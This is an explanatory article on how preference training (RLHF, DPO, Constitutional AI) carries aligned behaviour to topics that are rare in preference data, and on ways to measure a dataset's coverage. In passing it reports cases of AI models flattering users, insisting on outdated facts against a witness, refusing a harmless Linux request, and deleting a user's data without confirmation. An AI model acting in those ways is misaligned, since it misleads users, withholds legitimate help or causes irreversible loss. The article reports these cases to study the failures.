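# How well aligned behaviour holds on topics that are rare in preference data

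## What does it mean for a topic to be rare in preference data?

A topic is rare in preference data when few or none of the recorded comparisons concern it. Preference data record which of two or more answers to a prompt a person or a model judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data to shape how a model behaves, including which requests it declines, whether it admits ignorance, and how it responds to a user who is mistaken. Some languages, subjects and situations appear often in the data, and others appear a few times or never, but people ask about all of them. A model's behaviour on a rare topic depends on what carries over from the existing comparisons.

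### How a model learns from comparisons

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about a state governor, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009.

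The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce example answers. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Good examples are expensive to write, and for tact, tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

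Preference data consists of comparisons between answers. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that offices change hands and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and the record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

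A reward model turns many such records into a score. It is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores of two answers, A and B, to the chance that a judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score has no effect, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so each comparison adds a loss of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The reward model's accuracy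 is the share of comparisons in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers to a further set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A topic can therefore be missing from both the comparisons and the further prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the language model is to write it than at the start of training, uses that score in the Bradley-Terry formula, and widens the gap in score between chosen and rejected answers.

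Written principles are another source of judgments. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads a principle and two answers and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Training then proceeds as before. In its January 2026 post introducing a new constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude itself uses the document to produce training conversations, answers and rankings of answers. The company says it hopes that broad principles with reasons attached will generalise to novel situations where narrow rules would not. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. The lower cost makes it affordable to cover an obscure topic, but someone still has to think of prompts about it.

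### Aligned behaviour is several behaviours

A model that behaves well refuses harmful requests, such as for serious help with a biological weapon, and avoids over-refusal, or declining harmless ones. Lambert reproduces an early chat model's reply to a user who wanted to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The model declined to harm processes "or any other living being". A well-behaved model is also honest, which includes admitting doubt as well as making true statements. It resists sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. This overlaps with honesty, but a different kind of pressure causes it to fail. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell describes saying something hard to hear as a way of caring for a person. The model must also give useful help. Without that requirement, the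 others would be easy to meet, because a model could avoid assisting criminals by refusing everything.

Different aligned behaviours can change in different directions at once. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges at OpenAI compare faults in conversations with successive models. GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, but its faults more often concerned conversational tone. So it makes little sense to ask whether alignment holds on a rare topic without naming the behaviour. When the language changes, for example, a model might still refuse harmful requests but become less honest, or the reverse.

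### Languages, subjects and situations

A slice is a subset of prompts that share a language, a subject or a kind of situation, and any of these three can be rare in preference data.

Rarity is easiest to see across languages. Many languages have too little human preference data, which makes it harder to align models with the preferences people express in them, according to *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026). For example, a parent's question in Sinhala about whether a feverish child can take two medicines together may be rare in the data, even though similar questions are very common in English.

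A subject can be rare even when the language is common. For example, someone who restores pipe organs might ask in English whether it is safe to sand the old pipes indoors. Those pipes often contain lead, so a helpful answer has to include a warning the user did not ask for, but few annotators will have compared two answers about organ pipes.

A situation can be unusual even when the language and subject are ordinary. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, without making clear whether that meant certain cells or whole rows. The assistant assumed whole rows and supplied code without asking for confirmation or making a backup, and the user reported losing all the data. Plenty of training material covers spreadsheets, but less of it covers ambiguous requests with irreversible results. Changes in products also create unusual situations. OpenAI's *Safety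 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

The three kinds of rarity multiply when they combine. If a language, a subject and a situation each made up 1% of a dataset, and did so independently, their combination would account for one comparison in a million. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about a million preference pairs in total, so a dataset of that size would contain about one such comparison. This is why the long tail (the many slices that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of use) is hard to cover one slice at a time.

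A model can still behave well on a rare topic. Behaviour can carry over from one language to another (cross-lingual transfer). *Pak3H* (2026), which introduces an Urdu benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, cites an experiment in which preference tuning in English alone cut toxic output across 17 languages, in one small model from 46.8% to 3.9%. That is encouraging, but an average over 17 languages is a poor guide to behaviour in a culturally distinct language with little data. Behaviour can also carry over between subjects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits and found better behaviour beyond the domains used in training. Because rarity describes only the data, a model's behaviour on a rare topic has to be tested separately.

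### What rarity is easy to confuse with

Pretraining text is many orders of magnitude larger than preference data, and a topic can be plentiful in one and absent from the other. Japanese is common on the web, for example, but a dataset of English comparisons contains none of it. A model trained on both writes fluent Japanese but has never been trained on a judgment of a Japanese answer. If a topic is also scarce in pretraining text, the model may know little about it. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) collects evidence that performance falls non-linearly as facts become less frequent, and that models asked about such facts often give fluent but false answers when they should express uncertainty. More comparisons may teach a model to admit that it does not know an obscure fact, but they are a slow way to teach it the fact itself.

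Real cases tend to blur the line between a failure of alignment and a lack of ability. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where the epicentre was. The assistant confidently described a different earthquake. When the user objected, several times, it repeated the answer and denied that there was evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. Its sources were out of date, which limited what it could know, but insisting on them against a witness was a failure of honesty. Newer sources would have hidden that failure without fixing it. A lack of ability can also look like alignment. A model that can barely write a language can't give much harmful help in it, so it may seem safe only until its command of the language improves.

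Developers can also overlook a common behaviour. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests before release and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model. It began rolling the update back three days later. The behaviour had low salience, meaning that nobody was measuring it. A rare topic often has low salience as well, because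 a small trial seldom touches it, but developers need new data to address scarcity, whereas they can address low salience with a new measurement. Sheahan's approach lets developers look for problems without knowing in advance what they are. Its AI judges search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and these were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour.

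Rare prompts are different from rare outputs to common prompts. Suppose one model misbehaves on 10% of prompts in a slice that makes up 0.01% of use, which is one prompt in 100,000 overall. A second model has the same overall rate but misbehaves equally often on every kind of prompt. A tester who knows which slice to try has a better than 99% chance of seeing the first model fail within 50 prompts from that slice, but only about a 1% chance of seeing the second fail within 1,000 prompts of any kind. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a behaviour's probability is far below 1 in n, a sample of n almost always contains no instance, so it cannot distinguish one tiny probability from another.

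Research on rare outputs has developed its own methods. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query elicits a given bad behaviour. It then uses how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the tested volume. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models severely overuse computing resources, and finds that the rate varies substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts. An output that is rare across ordinary prompts may therefore be common on a kind of prompt that ordinary use hardly includes. Scarce preference data is most directly a problem of rare prompts.

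### How an average hides a slice

In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a slice with a 0.01% share contains 10 comparisons. A reward model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly, both inside and outside the slice, gets 7 of those 10 right. If its accuracy in the slice falls to 50%, it gets 5 right and no longer gives any useful guidance there about which answer is better. Overall accuracy drops only from 70% to 69.998%. No developer would notice that change, and ten comparisons are too few to distinguish 50% accuracy from 70% anyway.

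A larger dataset has more comparisons on a rare topic, but the topic carries no more weight in the average if its share stays the same. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,000 prompts, and a 0.01% slice of those is about three. The same slice of a million comparisons would be a hundred, but a fall from 70% to 50% accuracy on it would still lower overall accuracy by only 0.002 points. The average moves noticeably only when many slices fail together. A thousand slices of 0.01% make up a tenth of the data, so if accuracy on all of them fell from 70% to 50%, overall accuracy would drop by 2 points. Even then, you could not tell from the average which slices had failed.

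For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sorted 37,657 conversations into nine domains. Over 75% fell into four: health and wellness, careers, relationships and money. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (also quoted in Willison, 2026). The domain shares measure use, not preference data, so these figures do not show that thin preference data caused the sycophancy, but they do show that the rate in one domain can be far from the average. Although spirituality had the highest rate, Anthropic aimed its retraining at relationships, which was sensible by volume because that domain had the most sycophantic conversations.

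## How can the coverage of a preference dataset be measured?

Coverage is how well the prompts and answers in a dataset represent those the model will meet or produce in use. To find sparsely covered areas, a developer can count prompts by category, group them by meaning, measure how far a new prompt lies from the existing ones, or compare the dataset with a record of real conversations. A developer can also estimate how much is missing entirely. The results can conflict because each method ignores something that another takes into account, and most methods examine only the prompts, not the answers and judgments.

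### Early metrics left out the topics

As late as 2024, researchers comparing preference datasets had little beyond summary statistics such as token counts. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) proposed metrics of scale, label noise and information content, and tried them on four public datasets by training reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

They measured scale by how much a reward model improves as its dataset grows. More data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, it often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, gave the best safety results at every sample size, and 10,000 of its examples outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

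When the chosen and rejected answers were swapped in 30% of the records to simulate label noise, the reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. That is reassuring for a large dataset, where errors average out, but a slice with ten comparisons has too few for errors to average out reliably.

Shen and colleagues defined information content as the contrast between the two answers in a pair, and measured it with the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Training on pairs whose answers had a similarity below 0.8 helped the smallest reward model and made little difference to the larger ones. A dataset could score well on all of these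 metrics and still contain no comparisons about medicine.

### Counting by language and category

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count the prompts in each category. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts of five open preference datasets into 12 kinds of task. One dataset contains only code. In the other four, 38% to 51% of prompts were requests for information, and 3% to 7% were requests for advice.

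A dataset can have a larger share of a topic than another dataset but fewer examples of it. HelpSteer2 has the largest share of advice, 6.8%, but that is only about 730 of its 10,681 prompts. TuluDPO's share is 3.1%, or about 8,500 of its 272,898 pairs. The number of examples limits how many different situations the model can learn from.

Djuhera and colleagues also built their own mixture, UltraMix, by filtering the five datasets for good prompts, consistent labels and useful kinds of task. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and training on it gives a higher average score across 14 benchmarks. But only 0.1% of its prompts fit none of the named categories, compared with 1.5% in TuluDPO, which is roughly 200 pairs instead of 4,100. The benchmarks test areas such as knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, so they could hardly have detected the loss of those prompts.

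Languages are easier to count than tasks, because software can usually identify them and people agree on what they are. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (*SafetyPrompts*, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, with a cutoff in December 2024. They found that 113 of them, or 78.5%, were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The remaining 16 combined English with at least one other language. One of these reaches 106 languages by machine-translating English test cases, so the translations add no new situations. The other 143 datasets cover 31 languages in total.

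The 78.5% is a share of datasets, not of prompts, and the datasets range in size from 40 to 21.5 million prompts. Of the 144 datasets, 112 are for evaluation only. The figure is good evidence about which languages safety researchers work in, but only indirect evidence about preference data.

Any count depends on the categories used, and a category such as "advice seeking" includes advice about both organ pipes and pensions. Counting by source is even less precise. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the make-up of the RLHFlow dataset, which combines eight public sources into nearly 800,000 comparisons. About 27,000 of these come from PKU-SafeRLHF. UltraFeedback supplies 340,000, but these use only about 60,000 prompts, so each prompt appears in five or six comparisons on average.

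A dataset can also be broad on one dimension and narrow on another. PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), but they all spoke English.

Counting prompts also doesn't show what a model would learn from the judgments. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits people rewarded in several datasets, on a scale where 0 means no preference. Annotators favoured more polite answers in PRISM, with a score of 0.15, and in MultiPref, another set of human comparisons, with a score of 0.14. In general data from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, the politeness score was 0.01, and the score for less harmful answers was also close to 0. A dataset might therefore contain a thousand comparisons on a dangerous subject and still do little to train a model to refuse.

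### Grouping prompts by meaning

Clustering finds categories in the data instead of starting from a list. In k-means, a common method, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns every prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it to map a public preference dataset from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Users of the site see answers from two models side by side and vote for one or declare a tie. The dataset, Human Preference 140K, contains 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025.

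The researchers had GPT-5 mini describe each prompt in 12 to 20 English words, naming its domain and task and ignoring sentiment, style and difficulty. They embedded these descriptions instead of the prompts, so that prompts would be grouped by what people wanted rather than by the words they used. K-means sorted the descriptions into 400 clusters. GPT-5.2 arranged the clusters under broader headings, and the researchers corrected the result by hand, adding 10% of the headings and moving 13% of the clusters. The final map has 8 categories at the top level, 53 in the middle and 400 at the bottom.

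The researchers chose 400 clusters as a compromise after trying every hundred from 100 to 600. Clusters were noticeably more specific from 400 upwards, but smaller clusters give less certain scores, and the chance that two models' scores overlap grew almost linearly with the number of clusters. With 400 clusters, the average cluster has 339 votes. Each vote involves two models, so each of the 53 models appears about 13 times per cluster, and a win rate based on 13 votes has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 600 clusters, each model would appear between 8 and 9 times per cluster on average. With 100, it would appear about 51 times, but the average cluster would then have 1,356 prompts, which can cover many different topics.

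Even 400 clusters are too few to show rare topics. A topic that makes up 0.01% of this dataset has about 14 prompts, and k-means would normally group them with a larger topic. A question about sanding organ pipes would probably end up in the home maintenance cluster, where it would look well covered.

At the scale the map can show, prompts are spread very unevenly across topics. About 40,000 of them, or 30%, are about programming and software development. Over 1,000 are bare greetings such as "hi there". The answers to these greetings often barely differed, but users still picked a winner 79% of the time. Another 205 prompts ask how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question users like to try on new models. The greetings and strawberry prompts make the dataset larger but add almost nothing to its coverage.

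The unevenness affects results because models rank differently in different categories. Jung and colleagues compared the ranking in each middle category with the overall ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but 0.70 for web front ends and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset ranked in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. A different mix of prompts would have produced a different leaderboard, and a reward model trained on these votes would reflect the same mix.

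The English descriptions can also hide gaps in language coverage. A Sinhala question about a child's medicine would get almost the same description as the same question in English and fall in the same cluster, so the map would show the subject as covered even if every other prompt in the cluster were English. Crossing the clusters with the dataset's language labels would reveal the gap, but Jung and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

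Other algorithms can leave prompts ungrouped. HDBSCAN, for example, forms clusters only where embeddings lie densely together and labels the rest as noise. Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, applied it to conversations from 2023 on the same site. They found 29 topics, and the ten largest held over 78% of the prompts that were assigned a topic. They excluded the roughly 24,000 prompts that had no topic, having already removed everything that was not in English. They also set the minimum cluster size well above the default to keep topics broad. These choices suit a study of the main themes, but someone looking for rare topics would start with the 24,000 prompts that had no topic.

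### Sorting by what the behaviour depends on

For sycophancy, sorting examples by whether the user has said something false and how open they are to correction is more useful than sorting by subject. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by annotators in five countries. They kept the examples in which the user makes a claim, and had a language model label what each claim is about and whether it is true.

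| The user makes a claim about | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 91.7% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| Morals or relationships | 12.6% | 18.1% | 30.2% |
| Their own actions or work | 47.9% | 63.9% | 69.4% |
| Themselves | 13.3% | 9.8% | 37.0% |
| The nature of AI | 6.2% | 8.9% | 2.8% |

One example can belong to several rows, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The shares describe only examples that contain a claim, not the whole datasets. Among these examples, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are effectively all English, while Community Alignment is 29% English.

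HH-RLHF has about 2,400 examples in which users make a claim about themselves, but for a model to learn not to flatter people, some of those claims have to be ones it shouldn't endorse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported results only for slices with more than 100 comparisons, and both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena had too few involving unsupported claims about oneself. Community Alignment had enough, partly because each choice among four answers yields three pairs. In that dataset, the more agreeable answer lost more often than it won, by 7.7 percentage points. The other two datasets have too few of these comparisons to show whether their annotators prefer the more agreeable answer.

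Even where all three datasets have enough data, their judgments can favour different behaviour. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it, by 2.3 points. Counting can show that a slice has comparisons, but somebody has to read the judgments to find out whether they help.

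### Distance from the nearest prompts

Clusters describe a whole dataset. To find out whether the dataset covers one particular prompt, a developer can measure the distance to the closest prompt in it:

d(x) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(e(x), e(xᵢ)) over all training prompts xᵢ

Here e(x) is the embedding of the new prompt and cos is cosine similarity. A distance of 0 means that the dataset contains a prompt with the same embedding. A distance such as 0.3 can't be interpreted alone, because embedding models differ in how close together they place texts. The developer first has to set aside some ordinary prompts from the dataset and measure their distance from the rest. If only 1% of them are at least 0.3 away, the new prompt is unusual for this dataset. Averaging over the nearest 10 or 20 prompts prevents a single stray neighbour from making an isolated prompt look covered.

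This method needs no categories, and it can flag a prompt that k-means would have put in a large cluster. But the nearest prompt may be the wrong one to learn from. For example, the closest match to the question about sanding organ pipes might be about tuning an organ, at a distance of 0.2, while a question about sanding old window frames is at 0.35. The question about window frames is more likely to have taught the model to warn about lead. Embeddings capture subject matter well, but an answer is often risky for reasons other than its subject. An embedding model that handles Sinhala poorly may also place a Sinhala prompt almost anywhere, so distances are least reliable in the languages where developers most need them.

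### Diversity scores

A diversity score measures the spread of a dataset with one number. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 129 collections of prompts and analysed seven in detail. One of its measures is the average cosine distance between a prompt and the centre of its dataset. This was 0.50 for a set of business prompts, 0.55 for a medical set, and 0.79 for both OASST1 and ShareGPT, which are general collections of conversations.

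The score separates specialised datasets from general ones, as it should, but it is much worse at finding gaps. Two tight clusters at opposite ends of the space can have the same average distance as prompts spread evenly between them. The average also hides rare slices, as overall accuracy does. If a dataset of 10,000 prompts lost ten that each lay at a distance of 1, an average of 0.79 would fall by about 0.0002. All seven datasets are in English, so a dataset can rank among the most diverse on this measure without containing any other language.

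### Comparing with real use

Coverage depends on both the dataset and the prompts people send, so the most relevant test compares the two. For each slice, a developer divides its share of use by its share of the data. A slice that makes up 2% of use and 0.1% of the data has a ratio of 20, meaning it is 20 times as common in use as in training. Coverage coefficients in learning theory build on similar ratios.

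*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) compared requests from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, with those in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, and found the WildChat requests more diverse. It also classified each message by what the user was doing. In 26.5% of messages, the user was repeating a request and explaining what had been wrong with the previous answer. A list of topics would never show this, because it is a kind of situation rather than a subject. Datasets of single questions and answers contain no such messages, though this is a very common point for a model to give in to a user who is wrong.

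A sample of use has gaps of its own. People who got bad answers in their own language may have switched to English or left, in which case the sample understates demand in that language. Frequency also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Questions about two medicines for a feverish child may be a tiny share of Sinhala conversations, but a developer would still want comparisons on them. And the ratio can only be calculated for slices that someone has thought to define.

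### Estimating unseen topics

However large the sample, some topics will be absent from it. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from codebreaking work in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next prompt will be about one of them:

share of prompts on unseen topics ≈ N₁ / n

N₁ is the number of topics that appear exactly once, and n is the number of prompts sampled. If a developer samples 10,000 prompts, labels their topics, and finds 400 topics with a single prompt each, the estimate is 400 / 10,000, or 4%.

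A sample can be used to estimate how often new prompts will be on topics it doesn't contain. Removing one prompt from the sample of 10,000 leaves its topic unseen only if no other prompt is on that topic. This is true of 400 prompts, so a prompt removed at random has a 4% chance of being on a topic missing from the other 9,999. The next prompt to arrive has almost the same chance of being on a new topic.

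The same method works for topics that appear exactly once in the sample. They should account for about 2N₂ / n of future prompts, where N₂ is the number of topics that appear twice. If N₂ is 200, that adds another 4%, so about 8% of future prompts would concern topics with at most one example in the sample. With these numbers, the standard error of the estimate for unseen topics is about 0.3 percentage points, so their true share of future prompts probably lies between 3.4% and 4.6%.

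The missing 4% must be spread over many small topics, probably hundreds. A topic with even a 0.05% share would turn up five times on average in 10,000 prompts, and the chance of missing it completely is below 1%.

The estimate assumes that the sampled prompts are independent draws from the same source as future ones. If they come from a preference dataset, the 4% applies to the next prompt that the same annotators would write. To learn about users, the developer has to sample their conversations and separately check which of their topics are missing from the preference data. Repeated prompts can also violate the assumption. The 205 strawberry questions reflect a fashion among users, and a sample from another year might have none.

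The definition of a topic matters even more. The LMArena clusters would be useless here because k-means divides all the prompts among a fixed number of groups. These groups average 339 prompts, so probably none has just one, and the estimate would be at or near zero however many topics were missing. But if every differently worded description counted as its own topic, nearly all topics would appear only once and the estimate would approach 100%. The labelling has to both allow new topics and merge descriptions that mean the same thing. No single level of detail is correct, so it makes sense to calculate the estimate at several.

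### No agreed way to say that two texts are close

All these methods, except a plain count by language, depend on a judgement about which prompts are similar. There is no agreed set of dimensions for measuring that similarity, as there is in weather forecasting, where a forecast for an extreme storm clearly falls outside the past range of wind and temperature. Two prompts can share a subject but differ in language, intent, difficulty, tone or the consequences of a wrong answer.

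Results vary with the choice of tools. Bhandarkar and colleagues tried a second embedding model and got topics with negligible coherence. Shen and colleagues tried several and found the results highly correlated, but they were only comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt, an easier task. When Zhang and colleagues ran k-means on prompts from their seven datasets, the clusters overlapped heavily, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 means clean separation and 0 means that prompts lie about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. People also find some categories hard to separate. Two of the researchers labelled all 129 collections by hand, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86 on the domain but only 0.61 on the kind of thinking the prompts called for.

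The best opposing evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, who repeated their procedure for all six values of k and checked which prompts fell into categories with unusual rankings. The runs agreed on 86% of prompts, so the uneven rankings are unlikely to be an accident of one clustering. But every run started from the same kind of description, so the test shows that results are stable under one idea of similarity without showing that this idea is the right one.

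The objection is decisive against any single coverage score, but much weaker against a narrow statement, such as that a dataset has 40 comparisons in Sinhala about medicines. The dimensions can also differ by purpose. A study of sycophancy can usefully divide prompts by whether a claim is true, while a study of refusal would divide them by what the user intends to do. A developer can then check whether the model behaves worse in the slices that appear to have few comparisons, and drop the dimensions that don't help predict its behaviour.

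### The laboratories' data are private

Coverage is also hard to measure because most developers of leading models do not disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues point out. Shen and colleagues noted in 2024 that technical reports stressed the quality of these data but gave few or no details about them. All the figures above on the make-up of datasets come from public datasets. They bear directly on open models trained on those datasets but show much less about Claude or ChatGPT, because Anthropic or OpenAI may have bought thousands of comparisons in Sinhala, generated them with a model, or done neither.

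Outsiders can test how a closed model behaves on a topic that is rare in public data. If it behaves badly, they can't tell whether the company's preference data included few comparisons on the topic, the pretraining data included little text on it, or the comparisons favoured the wrong responses. Counts of comparisons by language, subject and kind of situation would settle the first question, and a company could publish them without releasing any prompts.

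## What does preference training learn where comparisons are few?

How well behaviour carries over to a topic with few comparisons depends on how much that topic has in common with others and whether the model learns the similarities.

### Sampling error in a small slice

Suppose that 70% of judges would prefer an answer with a safety warning to the same answer without one. A developer who collects n independent comparisons can estimate that share with a standard error of

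√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

If 70% of judges prefer an answer that includes a warning, the share measured in a sample has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with 10 comparisons and about 0.3 points with 30,000. With 10 comparisons, there is a 5% chance that most judges choose the answer without the warning and a 10% chance of a tie. With three comparisons, the chance that most choose the answer without the warning rises to 22%.

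Small samples can also exaggerate a preference. If 70% of judges prefer the warning, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the gap between the two scores at about 0.85. But with only three judges, there is a 34% chance that all of them choose the warning. In that case a wider gap always makes their choices more probable, so no finite gap fits best, and training keeps widening the gap until something stops it, such as the end of the run. The final gap then depends more on the training settings than on the judges' views.

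### Borrowing from other slices

These figures are calculated as if the model learned about each slice separately. A reward model uses the same parameters for all slices, so the 14-point figure is too pessimistic for those that share features. In a simple case, the model's score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, such as whether it warns of a hazard. If a warning deserves the same weight in every slice, comparisons about medicines and old paint also help to estimate that weight for organ pipes. The standard error for organ pipes could then be close to 0.3 points, even if the dataset contains no comparisons about them.

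The standard error of a reward model's estimate can understate the error on a rare topic when judges' preferences there differ from their preferences on common topics. Suppose that in 30,000 everyday comparisons, 70% of judges prefer answers without an unrequested warning because they find warnings tiresome, but only 30% prefer such answers to questions about organ pipes. If the reward model's features don't distinguish organ pipes from everyday topics, adding ten comparisons about organ pipes lowers its estimate only from 70% to 69.99%. The standard error is still 0.3 points, but the estimate is 40 points too high for organ pipes.

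Borrowing therefore helps when the disagreement between slices is smaller than the sampling error. With 10 comparisons from the slice, the everyday data give a better estimate than the slice's own data if the two true shares are within about 14 points of each other. With 1,000, the shares have to be within about 1.4 points. A developer with only 10 comparisons can't tell whether borrowing will help, because measuring the disagreement takes more comparisons from the slice.

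### A proposed bound for the long tail

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes a formula that combines sampling error with disagreement between slices. It is about circuits, which are groups of neurons that together do a particular job in a network. Liu hypothesises that reward models develop some circuits that respond mainly to rare inputs, and that these circuits are unreliable because they get little training. With the symbols simplified, the proposed bound is:

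error on rare inputs ≤ error on common inputs + a × √(k × log(1/δ) / N) + b × D

N is the number of rare training examples, k is the number of circuits that specialise in rare inputs, and D is how far those circuits diverge from the ones for common inputs. The accepted chance that the bound fails is δ, and a and b are constants. Raising N from 10 to 1,000 would divide the middle term by 10 and leave the last term unchanged.

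Liu's position paper states the bound without a proof, gives no values for the constants and reports no experiments. It also does not show that reward models contain such circuits, an idea it takes from research on how language models process rare tokens. The last term also looks wrong for large slices. A model could learn a slice well from a million examples even if the slice differed greatly from the rest of the data, but the bound would stay just as loose. The formula is best read as a hypothesis about which quantities matter.

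### Coverage coefficients

Learning theory describes the mismatch between training and use with coverage coefficients. Each is the largest value of a ratio between two probability densities. For prompts, the ratio compares use with the dataset:

C(prompts) = the largest value of p_use(x) / p_data(x) over all prompts x

For answers, it compares the trained model with whatever produced the answers in the dataset:

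C(answers) = the largest value of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) over all prompts x and answers y

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and μ(y|x) is the probability that the dataset's source would have given it.

A reward model's average error in use is at most C times its average error on the training data, where C is the coefficient. This holds because the average error in use equals the average over the data of each error multiplied by its ratio, and no ratio exceeds C. With a coefficient of 20, a mean squared error of 0.01 on the data could become at most 0.2 in use. If prompts and answers both differ from the data, their ratios multiply, so a prompt ratio of 20 and an answer ratio of 50 give a combined ratio of 1,000. If users send a kind of prompt that the data lack entirely, the coefficient is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

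This is a worst case because it allows for all the errors to fall where there is the least data, and it ignores anything the model can learn from other data through shared features.

### What DPO and online RLHF need

DPO is an offline method, meaning it learns only from answers already in the dataset. RLHF is online because the model writes new answers during training. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs much better coverage of answers than RLHF does.

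The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with true rewards that stay within fixed limits, and that the dataset's answers come from the starting model. It also assumes that the learned scores have a small mean squared error, ε, on those answers. The goal is to maximise the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. A larger β penalises drift more heavily.

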